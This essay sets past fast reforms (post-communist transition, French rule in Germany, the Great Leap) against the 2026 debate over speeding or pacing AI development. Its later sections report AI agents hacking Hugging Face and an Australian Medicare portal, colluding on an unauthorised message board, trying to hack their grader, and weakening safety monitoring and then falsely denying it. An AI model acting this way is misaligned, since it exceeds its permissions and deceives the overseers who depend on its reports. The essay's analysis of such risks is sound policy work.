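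Emergency measures tend to last longer than the emergency. Park Chung-hee declared martial law in 1972 and ruled until his death. Stalin justified collective farms by arguing that the Soviet Union had to catch up within ten years, and the farms lasted as long as the country did. In November 1991 Russia's parliament gave Yeltsin broad powers to reform the economy by decree for about a year. It then refused to extend them, and the conflict that followed ended in October 1993 when tanks fired on the parliament building. A new constitution made the president's decree powers permanent. Argentina is an exception so far. Congress granted Milei special powers for one year in July 2024, and they expired on time.

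Hardship also helped political rivals. A crisis can bring radicals to power, but the people who wanted the crisis have rarely benefited from it. The Nazis gained far more from the German slump than the Communists did, and a nationalist party came first in the party vote at Russia's election of December 1993. In Poland, former Communists won the 1993 election but kept the market reforms. Milei gained from an inflation crisis that other politicians had presided over.

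### When theory favours speed

Caution has drawbacks too, and economists analysed the trade-off between speed and caution while post-communist governments were facing it. *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1995) models a government that must choose the speed and order of its reforms without knowing how they will turn out.

In the model, the reforms are complementary: each works badly without the other. Nobody knows in advance whether the whole package will leave the country better off. If the government introduces both reforms at once, it gets any benefits immediately and avoids a period with only half the package in place. If it starts with one, people have to live through that period, but the government learns something about the likely result and can turn back while there is less to undo.

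The lecture notes *Transition* express the value of staged reform as the value of doing everything at once, minus the losses from delay and from the period of partial reform, plus the value of being able to reverse early.

Suppose a government wants to free prices and sell state firms, and the two reforms together have an even chance of working. If they work, the country gains 100. If they fail, it loses 60 in undoing both. Doing both at once is therefore worth 20 on average, which is half of 100 minus half of 60.

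Alternatively, the government frees prices first and waits a year. The half-reformed economy loses 10 during that year, but by the end everyone can see whether the combination will work. If it will, the government sells the firms and the country gains 90, because the benefits start a year late. If it won't, the government undoes only the price reform, at a cost of 20. The average result is half of 90, minus half of 20, minus the 10 lost while waiting, or 25, which makes staging the better choice.

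The comparison changes if, when the signs are good, there is a one-in-five chance that people who have profited from the first reform will block the second. If they do, the country gets stuck halfway and loses another 20 instead of gaining 90. This lowers the average value of staging to 14, which is less than the value of doing both at once. In this example, doing both at once is better whenever the chance of getting stuck is higher than about one in eleven.

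Staging also depends on the government learning something during the waiting year. If nobody could block the second reform but the government learned nothing that year, staging would be worth only 5, because the government would have borne the loss from waiting and then taken the same gamble.

Hellman saw a danger that partial reform would get stuck halfway. Roland (2001), in *Ten Years After . . . Transition and Economics*, points out that this fear is hard to reconcile with the claim that reforms depend on one another. If half a package works badly, voters won't want to keep it, so they will either complete the reforms or reverse them. This argument is good where voters decide, but weaker where a few people profit greatly from partial reform, as Russian oil exporters did, and have more influence than everyone else.

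The order of the reforms also matters. Roland recommends starting with the ones most likely to please people, who may then accept harder measures to keep what they have gained. A programme that starts with the most painful reforms risks a backlash against all of them.

Many advocates of speed wanted to make reforms difficult to reverse, and an example in *Transition* shows both the appeal and the problem. Suppose that under a reform, 40 of every 100 people will gain 30 each and the other 60 will lose 10 each. Nobody knows beforehand which group they will be in, so each person expects to gain 6 on average and supports the reform. Afterwards, the 60 who lost want to undo it. A reformer who has made that too difficult protects a large total gain, but also prevents a majority from getting rid of something that hurt them. The notes put Yeltsin's reforms in this category.

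According to the notes, when the total benefit is certain and the only uncertainty is who will win and lose, making a change all at once is at least as good as making it in stages. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right overnight on 3 September 1967. Most of Europe already drove on the right, so Sweden had little to learn from a trial, and a half-completed switch would have killed people.

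Post-communist reform involved far more doubt. Roland recalls that economists did not predict the huge fall in output after governments freed prices, and that China's long success also surprised them. Roland helped invent the model and is hardly neutral, but acknowledges comparing the case for speed as people made it around 1990 with a case for staging that had another ten years to improve.

Merlevede and Schoors (2005), in *On the speed of economic reform*, tested the theory with data from 25 post-communist countries. New reforms appeared to reduce growth at first, but countries that had already reformed more grew faster and attracted more foreign investment. Reversing a reform reduced growth. The economists then simulated fast and slow programmes for an average country and found that even a fairly small chance of reversal made the slow one better. Its advantage was larger when politicians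 cared mostly about the near future, and smaller when voters did. This result depends on how much new reforms initially reduce growth, which their full model estimates too imprecisely to rule out no reduction at all.

### The reforms that French armies imposed on Germany

After 1792, French armies occupied much of western and northern Germany. They and the rulers they installed abolished the guilds and what remained of serfdom, and introduced a civil code that made people equal before the law. The French chose where to invade mainly for military and ideological reasons, so the occupation is closer to a natural experiment than most radical reforms are.

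*The Consequences of Radical Reform* (Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues, 2011) compares 19 German territories, eight of which had spent between 3 and 19 years under French control. There are no good income figures for the period, so the paper uses the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000. West of the Elbe, this share rose from about 12 per cent in 1800 to 44 per cent in 1900 in the occupied territories, and from 8 to 36 per cent in the others. After allowing for permanent differences between territories, the paper estimates that 19 years of French rule had added 12 percentage points to this share by 1900.

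No benefit appeared before the second half of the nineteenth century. Acemoglu and colleagues think the reforms mattered only once industrial technology arrived and new businesses could take it up. They report that the positive effects are statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis, though no version shows harm. They suggest that the reforms may have worked because the French attacked so many privileges at once that the old elites could never fully restore them, but they say they can't show this. In Hanover, Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel, the old rulers came back and cancelled most of the changes.

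Kopsidis and Bromley (2015), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, objected that many of the reform dates were wrong. They changed 31 of 57, and dropped the abolition of serfdom because it had largely disappeared before the French came. This greatly narrows the difference in how long the reforms had been in force, on average, by 1850:

| Territories | Years in force, original dates | Years in force, corrected dates |
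|---|---|---|
| Occupied by the French | 32 | 33 |
| Unoccupied, west of the Elbe | 16 | 29 |
| Unoccupied, east of the Elbe | 25 | 32 |

Some of these corrections depend on what counts as a reform. Acemoglu and colleagues counted only five years of the civil code in Westphalia before 1850, because the code lapsed in 1815. Kopsidis and Bromley counted forty, arguing that Prussian law preserved the same economic freedoms.

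The new dates also do not change the 12-point estimate, because Acemoglu and colleagues based it on years of occupation. But the dates weaken the explanation that the reforms caused the faster growth. If unoccupied territories had similar reforms for nearly as long, something else probably made towns in the occupied territories grow faster.

Kopsidis and Bromley think coal explains the growth of towns, since the French had occupied both the Ruhr and the Rhineland, where mining and steelmaking took off after 1840. Acemoglu and colleagues had found similar results without the Ruhr, but they kept the Rhineland in. Kopsidis and Bromley's model also has a weakness, because it explains the growth of towns partly by the falling share of people working on farms, and much of urban growth is people leaving farms for towns.

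*Can Institutional Transplants Work?* (Edwards 2021) used more detailed figures for several hundred Prussian counties. Western Prussia had weaker landlords and more rural industry than the east before the French arrived, and most of the counties they controlled were in the west. After allowing for such regional differences, Edwards could detect no effect of French rule by the late nineteenth century.

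The German evidence gives little support to the claim that sudden reform made people richer, though it doesn't suggest that it made them poorer. It also tests the effect of speed less well than it appears to, because some of the territories in the comparison group had rapid reforms of their own. Prussia formally abolished serfdom in 1807 and by 1811 had opened most trades to anyone with a simple certificate. Often the difference between the groups was whether a foreign army had imposed the reforms.

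### Was speed really to blame?

The deadliest programmes all happened under dictatorships, which suggests that dictatorship may have caused the deaths. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine, because voters and journalists force the government to respond.

China allows a partial test of the effect of speed, since the same party and leader governed before and during the Great Leap. Farm output grew under the first five-year plan and collapsed within two years of the plan's end. The pace of change was the most obvious difference between the two periods, though Mao had also silenced many critics by then. Dictatorship alone doesn't explain the harm, because South Korea and Taiwan were also dictatorships and their industrial programmes caused no famine. Russia held elections in the 1990s, and they did not protect its people from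 the collapse of that decade.

In some cases, haste was a reason for coercion. Nyerere promised that nobody would have to join a village, then ordered everyone to move when persuasion proved slow. Stalin could have kept buying grain from peasants if he had accepted the rate of growth that their sales allowed. Speed and dictatorship therefore aren't separate explanations in these countries. Governments in a hurry made more mistakes and had less time to notice them, and because they were dictatorships, they could keep making people suffer the consequences.

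Another objection is that people remember failures better than successes. Hardly anyone mentions Sweden's traffic switch in an argument about reckless reform, because it went well. Studies that include every territory or country in a region are less prone to this bias, and their findings are much less dramatic than the famous disasters. In Germany, sudden reform may have made no lasting difference. In the post-communist countries, the strength of the case for staging reform depends on how likely a reversal is.

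Slow change also has victims, and they are easy to overlook. In 1989 Sen and the economist Jean Drèze compared India's death rate of about 12 per 1,000 people with China's of about 7. India had some 780 million people, so the difference amounted to 3.9 million extra deaths a year. At that rate, ordinary deprivation killed more people in India every eight years than China's famine killed in total (roughly 30 million). These deaths count heavily against slow progress, but they don't justify the Great Leap, which did not cause China's low death rate. Basic health care, schooling and a more even distribution of food contributed much more. Governments can expand those quickly without risking the harvest on an untested idea.

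The economist Albert Hirschman raised a more awkward problem for critics of speed. Hirschman (1988), in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, examined an objection that opponents of change have made since the French Revolution, that a reform will have a perverse effect, worsening the problem it was meant to solve. His 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* added two more standard objections. According to *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022), these are that a reform is futile because it will have no real effect on the problem, and that it endangers something else of value, such as liberty. Hirschman thought the right used all three especially often, though the left uses them too.

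The case against the Great Leap rests largely on a perverse effect, since a campaign to increase harvests reduced them. Caribbean slave owners also predicted perverse effects from abolition, but they were wrong about Antigua. Marx made a similar argument in favor of free trade, claiming that it would set workers free by making them poorer.

A clichéd warning can still be correct. Zhu Xi's warning against killing China's sparrows was a standard perverse-effect argument, but Zhu could explain how the harm would occur and name a country where the same policy had failed. The slave owners' best precedent, the killing in St Domingo, was weaker because it began as a revolt against slavery and was bloodiest after Napoleon sent an army in 1802 to regain control of the colony.

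Hirschman found a matching habit among reformers, who often claim that only immediate action can prevent a disaster. In a review of the book, the conservative American magazine Chronicles granted that this "imminent danger" argument is sometimes right, citing Chiang Kai-shek, who failed to carry out land reform in mainland China and went into exile on Taiwan. But predictions of disaster can be as careless as predictions of perverse effects. The Paddocks wrote in 1967 that India was beyond saving, when Indian farmers were already growing the wheat that would prove them wrong.

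## Arguments for speeding up AI, tested against the record

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development (Lifland, Halstead et al., *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on the whole industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed some form of the idea. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wanted the opposite.

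Each side warns of disaster if the other gets its way, the kind of argument Hirschman taught readers to check. The case for speed combines four arguments that rest on different evidence, so one can be wrong even if the others are right.

### Delay costs lives

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and called the deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented "a form of murder". He didn't say how many lives AI would save or by when.

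The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made a much more careful case. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped persuade many people that an AI far more capable than humans might wipe out humanity, and he still thinks it might. But in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people already die every day. He compares humanity to a patient considering a potentially fatal operation for severe heart disease, which will kill the patient if left untreated.

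Bostrom's simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that if the AI works as intended and defeats ageing, everyone will have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 more years on average. If the chance that the launch kills everyone is *x*, the average becomes 1,400 × (1 − *x*), which is more than 40 years as long as *x* is below about 97 per cent.

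He then asks how long to wait while researchers make the AI safer. The best waiting time is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk of launching today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Suppose the risk today is 50 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The formula gives a wait of a little over nine years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. Another year of work would then remove about 2 more percentage points. But about 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year, and four fifths of them would have survived the launch, so the gain no longer covers the loss.

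The answer depends heavily on how much longer people would live. Bostrom also considers a success that adds only 20 years to the average life. Putting that into the same formula, again with a tenth of the risk removed each year, gives much longer waits:

| Risk of killing everyone if launched today | Best wait if success gives 1,400 years | Best wait if success gives 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
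| 20% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 20 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 24 years |

So the case for hurrying rests largely on the promise of enormously long lives, for which there is no direct evidence yet.

Bostrom acknowledges that the paper counts only people alive today. He notes that his earlier work, which counted future generations, reached the very different conclusion that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. He also says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls this sort of disclaimer "a kind of deniability clause". In *Full speed ahead!*, he also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk.

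History gives some support to the argument for speeding up AI. Delay harmed people in the Caribbean, where apprentices died before they were freed, and a later Green Revolution would probably have left developing countries much poorer. Bostrom adds that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, much as Heyrick said that relief should go first to those who had suffered most. But India tried its new wheat on less than 2 per cent of its wheat land before relying on it, and an AI launch that might kill everyone can't be tried on a small share of people first.

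### A rival will get there first

In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. It argued that the country with the largest AI industry would set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had taken the argument further in 2024. As the newsletter essay *AI acceleration* summarises it, automated AI researchers could soon lead to superintelligence, and whoever built it first could gain a decisive advantage. If AI improves AI, a lead of a few months could become permanent, and a country that slowed down alone would then leave its rival to decide how much safety mattered.

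When CBS asked Huang in September 2026 whether slowing down might hurt America's position against China, he replied, "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else," according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. Taken literally, that is a case for speed with or without a rival, made by someone who sells the chips that both sides of any race need. He added that Nvidia would never ship anything unsafe. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, notes that only weeks earlier Huang had said companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. He now put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero.

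The administration has been less consistent than its slogan suggests. President Trump phoned Huang, who was on stage at a conference, and called fear of AI a hoax. But the White House also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and its Accord on Super Intelligence recommended outside checks on AI companies similar to those Amodei wants.

Stalin also argued that his country had to move fast to catch up with its rivals. The German invasion justified the steelworks he built in the east, but not his seizures of grain. Similarly, competition with China is a good reason to protect American models from theft, but it justifies skipping a safety test only if running the test would make the United States lose its lead.

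Slowing down may also shrink the American lead over China less than it seems. Chinese companies can train their models on the outputs of American ones (called distillation) and might steal American algorithms. Lifland and colleagues therefore argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, though nobody knows by how much. China also trains strong models of its own, so this point weakens the argument about rivals but doesn't refute it.

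### Safety comes from building and deploying

In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (February 2023), Altman argued that the best way to handle the problems of powerful AI was "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". People would get used to weak systems before strong ones arrived, and companies would find faults while the faults were still small. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists related arguments, including that safety work is probably better when researchers do it just before they build the dangerous system.

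Amodei now wants to slow AI development, but he agrees with much of this argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time couldn't deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He writes that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once researchers can examine the real system.

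This argument fits the record best of the four. Because farmers had grown IR8 rice, Indian breeders learned that it cooked badly and attracted pests. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack hurt nobody, but it revealed behaviour that people could not have observed in the chatbots of 2023.

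As with staged reform, though, waiting helps only if people learn something before the next step. If companies train the next model before anyone understands how the last one misbehaved, they take the risk of an experiment without learning from it. The time between models is shrinking because AI now does much of the work of building AI. So the argument supports building a system and then stopping to study it. Bostrom reaches much the same conclusion. He recommends moving quickly until the system exists, then pausing for some months or a few years before fully deploying it, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth."

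### Acceleration as a law of nature

The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote as "Beff Jezos", is the best-known founder of effective accelerationism, or e/acc. In 2022 he and another pseudonymous author wrote *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which starts from thermodynamics. Living things survive by capturing energy, and those that capture more tend to spread. On this view, civilisation, markets and machine intelligence continue the same process, so people should help it along rather than fight it. Unlike Nick Land, the movement mostly promises that people will benefit, although its founders also said they had no particular loyalty to biological life.

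Part of the case for speeding up AI doesn't depend on the physics. Nobody can foresee the best uses of a new technology, so many people trying different things will find more of them than a central planner will. A regulator that sets rules too early may also lock in a mistake. The Soviet economy of the 1970s, in which planners kept re-equipping old factories, is good evidence for this.

The argument from physics gives little reason to speed up AI. A forest fire also releases energy and spreads, but that is not a reason to light one. If acceleration is unstoppable, it is unclear why it needs a movement to support it. The German Communists also thought history was on their side when they dismissed the danger from Hitler. A handful of companies decide when to start the largest training runs, and governments can control the chips. Governments may fail to stop AI altogether, but as Polanyi argued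 about enclosure, a government that can't stop a change can often still influence its speed.

### The case for pacing and its critics

Amodei gave two reasons in September for changing his mind about the pace of AI. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

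He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and speed limits, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

In November, Amodei (2026) made more specific proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still rejects a complete pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He suggests a law that would stop companies from using a much more capable new model for AI research for the first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait on its own. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

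The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these measures would buy. According to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the middle estimates were:

| Measure | Delay |
|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait, required by law | About 2 months for fully automated AI research; 3.5 to 5 months for the automation of nearly all office work |
| 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps it up | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
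| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |

The estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the last one is slightly too low. But they are far short of the year or two Amodei hoped for. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, because making superintelligence safe may take many years and the American lead isn't that long.

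Häggström compared Amodei's September plan to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 km/h to 50 when they should stop. After the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he calculates that if six more generations of models lead to catastrophe, waiting 14 days for each will delay it by 84 days.

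Other critics question the motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but says all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race. Karpf also points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Anthropic went public in November, in the largest such sale on record. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, thinks calls for pacing might be sincere but that pacing would also help the leading companies. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the second essay, which suggests investors didn't expect the new limits to cost it much.

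A policy can be good even when it serves the interests of those who adopt it. Antigua's planters freed enslaved people immediately because they expected free labour to be cheaper, and that motive did not make the people less free. Anthropic's self-interest is less a reason to doubt its policy than to doubt that it will keep to its limits when they become expensive, a problem that a law would reduce.

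Pacing might appeal even to people who want AI sooner. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) is subtitled "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", which echoes a military saying about not rushing. The Great Leap Forward illustrates this, since China's grain harvest took years to recover from it. Similarly, an AI disaster that led governments to ban large training runs could delay AI more than pacing would.

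A badly timed pause could have the opposite effect. Bostrom warns that if companies kept buying chips and improving algorithms during a pause, AI might leap forward when it ended, without people having had any practice with the intermediate systems. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody yet knows what pacing would involve. Its supporters, like accelerationists, therefore need to explain how much time they want, what researchers will do with it, and how anyone will know whether it worked.

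### Does bad news travel?

AI companies were much more open about bad news in 2026 than Chinese officials were during the Great Leap. METR published its findings about the Hugging Face attack within weeks. OpenAI introduced a formal system for disclosing misbehavior by its models, and Fortune reported in October that the company had published 19 cases. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had gotten into the systems of three real companies during a security test.

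METR also investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as progress at twice the fastest pace it had sustained before AI contributed much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but didn't take part in the study, interpreted METR's report as showing that the company had already crossed that threshold. This correction came two weeks before Anthropic wanted to raise money, while a Chinese statistician in 1959 couldn't have published a similar correction, especially when the government was about to seek funds.

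But Anthropic let METR in voluntarily, and the public version of the report omits some material. Karpf compares outside evaluators without legal powers to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the fraudulent energy company Enron. He argues that bank supervisors can do their job because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines.

Disclosure has also been slow. Most of the cases that OpenAI published by mid-October dated from May or June. In June one of its agents broke into an Australian Medicare data portal, but the Australian government didn't hear about it until September, as Information Age reported in November. Three months is a short delay by the standards of famine reporting, but Amodei thought that as little as six months might separate the Hugging Face swarm from one that could take over the internet.

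On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to the manner of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was the job.

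Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, colleagues who haven't seen the evidence may decide to tell evaluators less. The three researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement. Peng Dehuai spent years under house arrest, while these researchers could take their case to reporters within days. Despite that large difference, the incentive to keep quiet is similar in kind.

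AI adds a problem that Mao didn't have, since the system being checked can itself give a false report. The agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hack the software that graded them. In October ABC News reported that OpenAI agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one had then falsely denied it. A company that relied on agents to monitor other agents could end up like a government whose statistical offices answered to the officials they were measuring.

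### Where the comparison with planned economies fails

Hanchung Lee, a machine-learning engineer, has compared company orders to adopt AI with the Great Leap Forward. If managers judge employees by how much AI they use, employees will build tools that nobody needs, much as villagers melted down good woks to make useless iron.

The comparison with the Great Leap Forward fails on the consequences. A manager who exaggerates the benefits of AI can't seize people's grain, as the Chinese state did after officials exaggerated harvests. Employees can resign, and a company that wastes enough money will lose business to one that doesn't. Companies that use AI can also be compared with the many that don't, since Fortune reported in December that only a quarter of American businesses use it. By the end of 1958, China had very few villages outside the communes to compare with those inside.

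AI companies also face tests that Soviet ministries never did. A customer who finds that a model writes bad code can switch to a competitor the same day, and the company sees the lost revenue. Export orders exposed weak firms in South Korea in much the same way. This feedback also explains why AI products have improved so quickly.

Customers punish only the faults that hurt them. Hugging Face wasn't using the agents that attacked it, and Australian patients hadn't chosen OpenAI. Similarly, no farmer in Punjab had to pay for the falling water table when wells drained it. Courts can correct some of this, and California sued OpenAI over the attack in November. Competition also makes waiting risky, because rivals can take a slow company's customers. A Soviet steelworks that fell behind schedule didn't face that risk. Amodei himself warns that commercial pressure can start "a race to the bottom".

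Most AI mistakes are easy to undo. A company can withdraw a faulty model from its own service in hours, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. The Chinese company Moonshot made one of its strongest models available for download in November. AI agents that had copied themselves across the internet might be even harder to remove. The worst case is losing control of a superintelligence. China could abandon its communal kitchens when it finally admitted they had failed, but people might have no way to regain control of a superintelligence.

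The historical record is an unreliable guide to the worst risks of speeding up AI or of slowing it down, because none of the past programmes could have killed everyone or cured ageing.

### Forecasts of ability and forecasts of benefit

The AI industry's forecasts of what AI would be able to do deserve to be taken more seriously than Soviet leaders' predictions of growth that never came. In early 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an AI about an 8 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned of sudden progress, said at least 16 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best models scored under 1 per cent. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70 per cent on the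 standard version. The Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, was proved with AI assistance the same month.

Predicting what will be built or produced is different from predicting how people will benefit. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, distinguishes the claim that superintelligence is coming soon from the claim that it would transform life soon afterwards, and notes that electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. Soviet planners predicted both higher steel output and better-fed families, and their steel predictions were much more accurate.

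The most ambitious benefit forecasts aren't due yet. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, or between 2031 and 2036. Early results are promising. In a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, its diagnostic system got 83 per cent of very hard cases right, against 36 per cent for doctors with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the doctors 47 per cent. The study used simulated cases, so it doesn't yet show that patients live longer.

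**Productivity** has risen sharply on some tasks. GitHub, which hosts software projects, rebuilt the program behind its coding agent in about three and a half months, with one engineer doing most of the work. Engineer's Codex reported in November that the engineer estimated the AI bill at about $120,000 and thought the job would once have taken a team a year or two.

AI has been slower to raise profits. In a McKinsey survey from August 2026, 37 per cent of companies reported any effect from AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. That figure doesn't measure the size of the effect, so gains could have grown among those companies, but it shows that better models hadn't brought gains to a larger share of companies.

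The claim that delaying AI leads to more deaths depends on how soon a more capable model would help patients, which is limited by the slowest step in developing and delivering treatments. Bostrom himself doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly, since new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach people. If hospitals can test 50 new drugs a year and companies already have 200 waiting, an AI that adds another 200 next year instead of the year after won't save anyone sooner unless its drugs are better than those already in the queue. More trial capacity would save people sooner, and governments could pay for it without waiting for a more powerful model.
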